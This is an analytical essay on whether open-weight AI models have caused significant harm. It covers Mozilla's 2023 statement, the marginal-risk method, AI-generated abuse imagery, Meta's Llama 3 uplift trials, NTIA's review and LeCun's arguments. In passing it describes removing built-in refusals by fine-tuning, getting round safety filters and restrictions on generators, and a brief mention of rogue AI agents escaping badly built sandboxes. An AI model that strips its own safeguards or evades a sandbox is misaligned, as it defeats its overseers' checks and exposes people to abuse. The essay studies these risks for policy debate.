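# The case that open-weight AI models have not caused significant harm

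## What the claim says, and how Mozilla's signatories put it in 2023

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Since 2023 Meta, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and other researchers, companies and civil-society organisations have defended the release of such models against warnings that criminals would use them to build biological weapons, break into computer systems or spread disinformation. They argue in part that the models have been available for years and that the predicted disasters have not happened, or have been no worse than those that other technology already made possible. Some versions of this argument are stronger than others.

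### Open and closed models

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A closed model stays on its maker's servers. People use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the maker can monitor their use and cut them off. ChatGPT works this way. Meta's Llama language models and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion are open-weight, meaning their developers release the weights. Meta and others often call such models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private.

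Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list what sets open models apart: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run on the user's own hardware, weak monitoring, and the developer's inability to take the model back. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing a file, but people who already have copies can keep using them and passing them on. Meta offered the first LLaMA weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence, but someone soon leaked them to the public, in March 2023, and Meta could not take them back.

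Safeguards are also weaker once the weights are released. Fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes a model's behaviour, can remove the developer's built-in refusals. Closed models have a similar weakness when their developers let customers fine-tune them. A release can't be undone if evidence of harm emerges later, so both sides rely heavily on the record of earlier releases.

### Three claims under one name

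The boldest defence of open models is that they have caused no significant harm. One large, well-documented harm is enough to refute this claim.

A more cautious version of the claim is that people have done harm with open models, but openness added little to that harm because the same people could have used a closed model, a search engine or older software. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2024, using web search as his baseline. A list of abuses can't settle this claim, because that requires showing what would have happened without the release.

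Finally, some advocates hold that openness prevents more harm than it causes, because outsiders can find flaws, build defences and keep powerful companies in check. This net-safety claim could be true even if open models had caused a great deal of harm. It is the hardest of the claims to test, because prevented harms leave little evidence.

### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* at the start of November 2023, in the week of the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories begin by saying that AI governance is at a critical juncture. They call for openness, transparency and broad access to be a global priority in order to mitigate "current and future harms from AI systems", so they assume that AI is already harming people.

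The signatories then concede that openly available models carry risks and vulnerabilities, since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They reply that the same has proved true of proprietary technology "time and time again", and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They cite no study, figure or case for either point. The comparison also shows only that both sorts of technology carry the same kinds of risk. It doesn't show how much abuse each permits, and it leaves out that the maker of a closed model can respond to abuse by withdrawing access.

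Mark Surman and Camille François, whose names head the list of signatories, went further a few days later. They wrote in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) that internet history shows proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused", but they gave no rates of abuse to support the comparison.

The appeal to scrutiny is better supported, though much of the support comes from ordinary software. Surman and François point to open-source work that caught critical bugs in the tools developers use to build AI. *AI Insight Forum*, Surman's (2023) submission to the US Senate, gives an example from AI models. Researchers used open models to develop a method for testing the safety filters of popular closed chatbots, and in doing so revealed a possible line of attack. This example seems to show a risk of open models as well as a benefit. The researchers could work out the attack because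 they had open models to practise on, and so could anyone else. The makers of the closed chatbots could then repair their filters, but nobody can force a repair onto copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The signatories then call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to protection from society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". This criticism applies only to the view that there is no other path, so a person could agree with it and still think that some models should stay closed.

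The signatories also argue that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation, while open models can inform public debate and improve policy. They say safety, security and accountability require openness and transparency. They acknowledge that people disagree about what "open" means for AI, and say this should speed up the work. They ask for investment in independent research, in tools that help regulators monitor large systems, and in lower barriers for new developers. They end by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison".

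Mozilla's signatories argue that openness makes technology safer on balance, a general principle they support by appealing to history. Their comparison with proprietary technology leans towards the claim that open models add little risk, without quite stating it. They do not assert that open models have caused no significant harm.

### Who signed, and what they disagreed about

The statement drew 1,821 signatures. Some of the best-known signatories had a professional stake in open release, including LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI, and Julien Chaumond of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Others were known as critics of the industry, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and the researcher Deborah Raji. The security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and serving ministers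 from France and Taiwan also signed.

A coalition this broad could agree only on something general. The signatories write that they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", but agree that open, responsible and transparent approaches will be critical. Their views could differ widely. A week after the summit, Surman told senators that small firms and open-source developers should not escape regulatory oversight or binding rules. He warned of companies that use "narratives of openness as a facade", and he wanted the law to distinguish a small non-profit research group from a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy. He named no company, but the description fits Meta, whose chief AI scientist had signed the same statement.

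Meta had gathered signatures for a three-sentence statement in July 2023, when it released Llama 2. The signatories back an "open innovation approach", say that it brings visibility, scrutiny and trust, and predict that opening "today's Llama models" will let everyone benefit. They do not mention misuse. The title also refers only to "Today's AI", so signing did not commit anyone to supporting the release of later, more capable models. Many of the signatories are investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen, Reid Hoffman and senior people from the chipmakers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. A number of academics also signed. Chaumond signed both this statement and Mozilla's, as did John Borthwick of the company Betaworks. Mozilla's signatories are more candid about risk, and they make a broader claim because they defend openness in general without limiting which models they mean.

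### Marginal risk, step by step

Neither group offered a way to find out how much openness adds. Kapoor and colleagues proposed one in February 2024. At least nine of the 25 authors had signed Mozilla's statement, Pineau among them, so the method comes in good part from people friendly to open release. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. An analyst works it out in six steps:

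1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, say how someone would carry it out, and say who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different means.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters wrote phishing emails before there were language models, and the analyst needs to know how much damage they did.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing child abuse images).
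4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a model only repeats biology that is on Wikipedia, it duplicates a risk. If it lets people do something new, or overwhelms a defence, it adds one.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the addition. Defences adapt, and the models may help to build them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including guesses about how fast models will improve.

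The choice of baseline in the fourth step can decide the result. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held at Columbia University, gives two baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies. Suppose that open and closed models both help a criminal more than a search engine does, and by the same amount. Open models then add risk compared with the web but none compared with closed models. A closed model is not automatically the safe alternative, and Kapoor and colleagues insist that analysts examine how good its safeguards are.

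They applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They write that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but on its own it does not show that open models raised the risk. The one study that covered every step, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, dealt with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and its evidence pointed to added harm.

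Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves, the first being the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, such as the free testing kit Metasploit and fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails. Defenders had layered security and bounties for people who report bugs. On the fourth step, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. Advertisements on the dark web promised such tools, but it was unclear whether these used open models. A closed model might not have stopped attackers either, because checking code for flaws is ordinary work and the model's maker would struggle to tell an attacker from an engineer. In the paper's demonstration, ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both identified the same memory error in a piece of code. Defenders were already using language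 models to extend their fuzzers and explain malware.

The paper judged the marginal risk low in early 2024, on the stated assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable in the second case, digitally altered sexual images of people who did not consent. Here too there was plenty of existing abuse. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older face-swapping methods. But users could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared the result, people with no skill could use it. Users also easily got round restrictions on open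 generators, while the makers of closed ones could enforce theirs. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real incidents with "clear, demonstrated harm". They were pessimistic about defence because the models run on a phone or a laptop and so can't be contained, and because people would go on misusing those already released even if every future model had strong safeguards.

That verdict deserves extra weight because it runs against the sympathies of many who signed it. Advocates also tended to leave it out when they passed the research on. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, organised a letter to the US Commerce Secretary with nearly 50 signatories. Mozilla (2024) summarised the letter's case with a plain version of the little-added claim: research from Stanford and Princeton emphasised "limited evidence that open models create new risks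 not present in closed models". That is a fair account of the research on phishing or biological weapons, as long as readers don't take thin evidence of added risk as good evidence that the risk is small. The summary omits the finding on sexual images. The letter's signatories also wanted policy to focus more on applications than on models, which is in tension with Surman's advice to the Senate four months earlier to be sceptical of regulating AI only at the point of use.

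Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. It cannot settle whether a developer should release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks or consider the downsides of keeping the model closed. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. It can therefore test the little-added claim for each type of misuse, but it cannot test the net-safety claim.

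### The record on sexual image abuse

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case for the no-harm claim. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds such material online and works to remove it, published its first study of AI-generated material, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, in October 2023. Like Mozilla, it had the Bletchley summit in view. Its analysts examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month, and assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal. They judged 2,562 to be criminal under the law on realistic images and another 416 under the law on drawings and other non-photographic images. Perpetrators could legally download everything they needed, then work offline with no opportunity for detection. The foundation contrasted this with the hypothetical dangers that dominated discussion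 of AI, and asked for regulatory oversight of models before developers sell them or release them openly.

The Internet Watch Foundation's later counts are higher. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

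These numbers are a poor guide to the rate of growth. The totals depend partly on where analysts look and on what the public reports, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the combined total for 2025 only 14 per cent above that of 2024. That total included more than 3,400 additional videos, so the count of still images must have fallen, and the jump in early 2026 is measured from that dip. AI-generated material also remains a small share of the abuse imagery the foundation deals with. But its analysts cannot see into encrypted networks or private devices, so the true quantity is surely larger than their count.

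No published figure shows what share of AI-generated abuse images comes from open models, and offenders can strip out the data that would identify the model used. Indirect evidence still points strongly to open models. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders, who value working offline and without moderation. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services, for fear that the activity could identify them. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Thiel and his co-authors found in 2023 that most computer-generated abuse imagery came from the Stable Diffusion family. In December 2025 analysts found 202 customised models on a single forum, some trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. Offenders can train such models privately because they have the weights.

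The forum bans are evidence against the little-added claim, because if these offenders avoid closed services out of fear, it is hard to argue that they would have made the same images with a closed model. They could have made some with older software, but with much more effort. The foundation also describes a survivor, now in her twenties, whose childhood abuse images offenders have used to train models that anyone can download for free. For image generators, then, the no-harm claim is false, and the little-added claim looks very weak.

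Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk method, accept most of this. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, they report "very little evidence" that open language models help bad actors more than closed ones or non-AI tools do, but they say open image and voice generators do pose significant risk by comparison. When people used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of Taylor Swift, Microsoft quickly fixed it, and nobody can do that for an open model. But generators have become so cheap to train and run that they see no prospect of policing everyone who might build or misuse one. They want governments to target misuse and the platforms that distribute the images, rather than restrict the release of models.

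The distinction is fair, and it matters for Meta, whose 2023 Llama releases were language models. But drawing it means giving up any general claim about open models. Part of the policy proposal has support from people who work on the abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a UK bill, before the House of Lords in March 2026, that would make it a crime to make, possess or supply a model adapted to generate child abuse images. The foundation also wants checks before release, which Narayanan and Kapoor think are unjustified. Neither approach addresses the copies of Stable Diffusion that offenders already have on their computers.

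## Zuckerberg's 2024 letter and Meta's own tests of Llama

Llama produces text and code, so Meta can defend it without defending image generators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended it on 23 July 2024 in a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta released its Llama 3.1 models the same day. The largest has 405 billion parameters, and according to TIME, Meta presented it as the first open model to reach the "frontier" of AI capabilities. Meta's researchers also published the results of their safety tests, which are better evidence than the letter because Zuckerberg argues mainly by analogy and prediction.

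### The safety argument in the letter

Zuckerberg divides harm from AI into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that the people running a system did not want, such as bad health advice. He also counts most catastrophic scenarios as unintentional, including one in which a model pursues some goal at humanity's expense. He argues that openness makes unintentional harm less likely because many outsiders can examine the model.

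He supports this with an analogy to software. He writes that open-source programs have historically been more secure because people could scrutinise them, and he cites Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed rivals. But programmers can read Linux line by line, correct a fault and send the correction to everyone who uses it, whereas nobody can read a model's weights in that way. In a submission to the US government that March, Meta (2024) had conceded that the developer of an open model can't issue patches as it could for ordinary software. Part of the analogy does hold. Meta's submission describes how researchers tricked its chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, which helped the company make BlenderBot 3 more resistant, although the repair reached only the newer model.

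Zuckerberg argues that because models learn from information already on the internet, the starting question for intentional harm should be whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with what they quickly find through Google. This premise is testable, and it is weakest where a model does more than retrieve information, for example by writing working code or explaining why an experiment failed. Zuckerberg accepts that individuals may one day use AI to create entirely new harms out of public information. His baseline is also narrower than the one in Meta's March submission, which asked the government to judge marginal risk against closed models as well as older technology.

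He then predicts that if everyone can get models of roughly the same generation, governments and large organisations will use their greater computing power to keep smaller attackers in check. He again argues by analogy, this time with Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch people who use weaker ones. But Meta owns those networks and can delete a post or close an account. A hospital under attack has no such power over the attacker's computer, and it may not have more computing power either. Such systems also cannot reach the offenders who make abuse images offline.

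Two critics quoted by TIME disputed this step with predictions of their own. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI argued that defenders have to succeed every time while attackers need to succeed only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment takes years to deploy. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama for their own ends. He added that poorer countries with young institutions would suffer most from AI-powered attacks.

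Zuckerberg's last argument is that closing American models "will not work" against China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. He concludes that a world of closed models would leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best systems, while universities and small businesses went without. He gives no evidence of how often models have been stolen, though Meta's March submission cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI trade secrets from Google. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". The disagreement depends on how hard theft is. If it is easy, keeping models closed delays China only briefly, but if it takes a long and risky operation, releasing them openly gives China substantial help.

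Zuckerberg acknowledges that openness benefits Meta. He describes years of frustration with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a cut of sales through its App Store, and he wants Llama to become an industry standard so that no rival can do the same with AI. Meta doesn't sell access to its models, so it loses little revenue by giving them away. Closed developers do sell access, and he suggests this may be why they lobby against open models. That point is fair, but Meta had a stake in the law too, because bills then before the California legislature and the US Congress would have limited what it could release. Zuckerberg was still warning about concentrated control of AI in an August 2026 essay, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Because both sides had money at stake, independent testing would be valuable, but Meta ran the main trials of Llama 3 itself.

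### What binds someone who has the weights

Meta uses three kinds of protection for Llama, which vary in strength, and the first is advice. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) tells developers how to choose a use for their product, write a policy on what it may produce, train the model to follow that policy, and attack the product themselves to find its faults. It also recommends filters and a way for users to report bad output. Each company decides which practices to adopt through its own legal and risk procedures. The guide acknowledges in passing that some risks from misuse of generative AI "have already surfaced online", including illegal content.

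The second is a contract. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits many uses, including terrorism, child exploitation, malware, fraud, weapons development, espionage and any military use. The Llama 3.1 licence makes compliance with the corresponding policy a condition of use. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta can't see what happens on other people's computers, and it asks anyone who learns of a violation to report it by email. The licence is also unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit fraud.

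Llama Guard 3, the third protection, is a separate model that flags requests and answers in hazardous categories. Meta's researchers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it cut Llama's violations of their safety rules by 65 per cent on average across their benchmarks. In English it cut violations by 86 per cent but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. A developer who wants a well-behaved product has good reason to use it, but someone running Llama at home for a harmful purpose can leave it out.

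This limits another of Zuckerberg's claims, that Llama with its safety systems will probably be safer than closed models. That could be true for unintentional harm, where the developer is trying to avoid harm, but the useful test for intentional harm is one of the model without its protections.

### The cyberattack trial

Meta ran that test, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of it. Sixty-two Meta employees tried to break into computers, with and without an unmoderated version of the 405-billion-parameter model. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half, the "novices", had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal but lacked that expertise.

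Each person attacked two practice machines hosted by the training service Hack The Box, with an hour for each. They could use a search engine but no language model on the first machine, and the search engine and Llama on the second. Half of each group attacked the machines in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the result. An attack had four phases: identifying the services running on the target, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control. The researchers checked the participants' reports against records of what they had typed.

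Novices completed 32 phases without Llama and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent. Where they reached the same phase both times, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with Llama. Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.75 for experts and 0.34 for novices. The novice figure means that if Llama made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Meta concluded that the model gave no significant uplift, or improvement in what people can do, over web search.

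The finding of "no significant uplift" does not rule out uplift. If the novices' two totals are treated as independent counts, a rough approximation, the 95 per cent range for Llama's effect runs from about a quarter fewer phases to nearly twice as many. A threefold improvement is therefore unlikely, but quite a large one remains possible. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could detect only large effects and that the sample was "smaller than preferred".

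The same caution applies to the finding that no novice finished. With 31 people and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, which would matter if thousands of people were trying. An average gain can also be small even when a few people gain a great deal, and those few may be the ones who do the damage.

The design could have biased the result in either direction. Everyone used Llama second, so they may have carried over techniques from the first hour, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. They may also have been tired or late for a meeting, which would have the opposite effect. One participant waited for the model to finish its long answers for the sake of the observers. The machines came from Hack The Box's easiest categories, and participants didn't have days to learn how to use the model well. Meta's staff also may not resemble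 real attackers.

Meta also tested whether the model could attack a computer by itself. In 23 runs against a Windows machine, the 405-billion-parameter model found open ports and services but failed to exploit any weakness. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks low. They noted, however, that they had not tried more elaborate prompting, and that a skilled person might get better results by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to other tools.

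Two further tests used other AI models as the baseline. In simulated phishing conversations, human graders scored Llama's persuasiveness at 2.62 out of 5 and GPT-4 Turbo's, a closed OpenAI model, at 2.90. The test used only four graders, and language models played the victims. In a test of attacking small programs with deliberate security flaws, Llama outperformed GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth. Meta called this incremental progress, and the programs were simpler than real software. Still, the open model offered more capability on this task than its closed peer, and web search can't serve as the baseline because it does not attack programs.

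### The chemical and biological trial

In the second uplift study, Meta asked teams of two to write plans for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. They had six hours to cover how to acquire an agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers the researchers had loaded in advance.

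Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan for accuracy, detail, and its chances of avoiding detection and succeeding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no significant uplift, whether the researchers analyzed all the teams together or the chemical and biological plans separately. They judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

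This design was better than the cyberattack trial's in one respect, because separate control teams remove the problem of people learning between rounds. Meta also gave the model generous help. But it doesn't report how many teams took part or how they scored. The researchers say they calculated in advance how many participants they would need, but not how large an effect they were looking for, so readers can't work out what size of uplift the study ruled out, which they can roughly do for the cyberattack trial. The study also assessed written plans rather than laboratory work. A team with a good plan could still fail in the laboratory, and a model could be most useful there, when something goes wrong over weeks of work.

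Both trials support a modest version of the claim that Llama 3 added little. In mid-2024, over a few hours, it did not greatly expand what people could do with web search. The trials are weak evidence about later models, which may have abilities that Llama 3 lacked. They may not even be conclusive for Llama 3, because people can keep fine-tuning the released weights and attaching new tools to them.

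The tools have changed since Meta's trial. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a systems engineer with no hacking experience who solved four of five contest challenges with an AI hacking framework. One person's result doesn't show how the average novice would do, and the challenges were different from Meta's. But it is still a good reason not to treat a trial of a 2024 chatbot as evidence about AI that can carry out an attack step by step.

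### What the US government concluded

A week after Zuckerberg's letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its own assessment. President Biden had ordered it in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments, including one from Meta.

In its submission, Meta warned that closed models give "an illusion of security", since weights can leak and safeguards can fail. It gave phishing as an example of a danger that language models do not necessarily increase, because phishing is an old fraud and does harm only if the recipient acts on the email. It accepted that hostile states and criminals would probably use open weights, but said they would use closed models too. Meta did not hold that every model should be open. It said, for example, that it had given only a small group of researchers access to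 Audiobox, an audio generator, partly because people might use it to impersonate voices. But when NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Meta named the risk that the United States would restrict open models while other countries did not.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) favoured leaving open models unrestricted for now. The agency found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and prepare to act on them. This was a policy victory for Meta, but the agency did not find that open models are harmless.

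On chemical and biological weapons, NTIA agreed with Meta that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet. But it reported that people were already using open models to make child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. It also said that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal login credentials, which is too tentative to count as documented harm. Meta had used phishing as an example to show that language models added little, but NTIA thought that phishing and similar deception might be where open weights helped attackers most in the near term.

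NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released. It counted a future model's risk only where it exceeded that of models already released, which makes sense for policy, since nobody can recall the old ones. But each release then raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The agency seems to have seen this danger, as it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

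### Llama and the Chinese military

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on Llama. The story, by James Pomfret and Jessie Pang, ran in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). It described a paper from that June by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on military dialogue to make "ChatBIT", a system for gathering and processing intelligence and answering questions relevant to operational decisions. They hoped later to apply it to strategic planning and command. Other Chinese papers described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air, and Llama to process data for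 the police.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, but the contract could achieve little because Meta had no practical means of enforcing it. A spokesperson added that one "outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, questioned what ChatBIT could do, since its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Later that month Meta changed its policy to allow use by US government agencies, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore.

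The Reuters story documents use of the model but no resulting harm. The researchers did not say whether the military had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. No one traced an injury, an attack or an intelligence success to it. The policing work may come closer to harm, since such a system could help a state repress its citizens, but the story identifies no victim.

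It is also unclear how much Llama added. Meta's March submission had already listed strong models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and the researchers could perhaps have started from one of those. They chose Llama, presumably because it saved them work. They did not need the espionage Zuckerberg described, which is awkward for his argument about China.

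## Yann LeCun's argument that earlier warnings proved wrong

People have warned about releasing language models since 2019, and Yann LeCun thinks events have proved them wrong. His argument draws on a longer record than that of Zuckerberg and Meta's researchers, who argued from what Llama could do in 2024. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up working on a different kind of AI (Smith, 2025).

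LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies today's AI. He also has a stake in whether open models are judged harmful. According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, he proposed making the first LLaMA open, although Meta's lawyers warned that regulators might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries using it.

### From caution to "zero concerns"

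LeCun's early statements were careful. In September 2023 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that people would use AI for good and bad ends, as they had used earlier technologies for phishing and misinformation (LeCun 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He recommended sharing "current technologies" openly but said that not every model can or should be open. In an interview with TIME in January 2024, he called much of the talk about misuse "complete fantasy", but added that future systems were "a different story".

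In December 2024, LeCun told the UN Security Council that predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation "have clearly been overblown", according to the official account of its *9821st meeting* (2024). He also said there is no evidence that current AI poses a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. This is about as close as he comes to saying that open models have done no significant harm, though his claim is that they have added little to existing threats.

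LeCun went further in June 2026, when he said in a keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week that the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons were "very, very widely overstated". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview from that October, reports that he also had "zero concerns" about a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which he blamed on badly built sandboxes.

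LeCun told TIME that future systems were a different story, yet he judges the systems of 2026, which did not exist then, much as he judged earlier ones. That is consistent if language models have not changed in kind, as he believes. But it means that his reassurance depends on his view of what the models can do, and only partly on the record. He also did not mention AI-generated sexual images, where the record is worst, to the Senate, the Security Council or the Open Source Week audience.

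### The GPT-2 case

ifeng's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes LeCun's posts about a video of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testifying to Congress. LeCun reposted the video on 22 November 2026 and accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers for seven years, since GPT-2, to get open models outlawed. In the comments he called the circle around Amodei a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself.

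In the July 2023 video, Amodei says that developers lose control of a model once they release it openly, which is true, and that this could lead somewhere very dangerous. He doesn't say by when, so three years without a catastrophe do little to refute him.

GPT-2 is a better test, because OpenAI held a model back and then released it. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue text from a headline or opening sentence. OpenAI, where Amodei was vice-president of research, announced it in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. AbuAssar, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, quotes OpenAI as citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The worry was that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and misinformation. OpenAI released a much smaller version and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The next day,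 New Scientist called the fears exaggerated.

OpenAI then released two intermediate sizes. The second, with 774 million parameters, came out in August. OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that malicious use of the August model, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change that plan.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, along with its findings. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the August model 6.72, and a version with 355 million parameters 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the small gain over the August model made it more inclined to release the full one. But it also found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse and that detection was difficult, with a success rate of about 95 per cent against the largest model.

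OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. The security company Sophos (2019) quoted OpenAI as saying it had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for it or carried it out. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of all threats.

The ifeng report treats the scores of 6.72 and 6.91 as proof that the alarm was unfounded, since the supposedly dangerous version of GPT-2 was hardly more convincing than the smaller one. But the scores come from OpenAI's own review, and OpenAI cited them as a reason to stop withholding the model. They compare the full model only with one that was already public, so they don't show how much GPT-2 added to what a human forger could do. Rating single texts also can't measure the main fear, which was the volume of fake text the model could produce.

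The usual reply to LeCun is that the staged release was a precaution, so the absence of harm afterward does not show that a prediction was wrong. OpenAI had not predicted a disaster. It was unsure, so it released a little at a time and watched what happened. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some.

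The reply has limits, because precautions have downsides and OpenAI heavily publicized this one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". LeCun can fairly cite GPT-2 as a case where the alarm was greater than the danger.

It is much weaker evidence about later models. Bengio (2023) reminded the Senate in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. OpenAI itself wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow over time.

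### Knowledge that is already public

LeCun also argues that language models only pass on what people have already written down. He told TIME that the research organisation RAND had studied whether current models made it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons, and summed up the answer as "it doesn't". RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model, which, as with Meta's trials, is a weaker result than his summary suggests.

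LeCun put the point more carefully at the UN in June 2026. He said that models almost never provide information that a textbook or library lacks, and that they "just accelerate the access to it and widen the access". But faster and wider access could add risk if it reaches people who would never have found or understood the textbook. His better argument is that getting a recipe is the easy part and building a bioweapon is "incredibly complicated", though this is less reassuring if a model can help with the building.

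In the same keynote, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models can invent new things "a little bit" because a computer can automatically check whether a program or a proof is correct. Many cyberattacks can be checked the same way, since an attempted break-in either works or fails. The argument from existing knowledge is therefore weakest for cyberattacks, given LeCun's own account of what models do well.

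He repeated the exception in Seoul that October. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In June he had told the UN audience that users can always get round such fine-tuning with a prompt the designers did not foresee, and had called language models "intrinsically unsafe". The June statement is the better guide to open models, because their users can also remove the fine-tuning. His reassurance therefore depends on the claim that the models have nothing very dangerous to reveal.

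### The printing press

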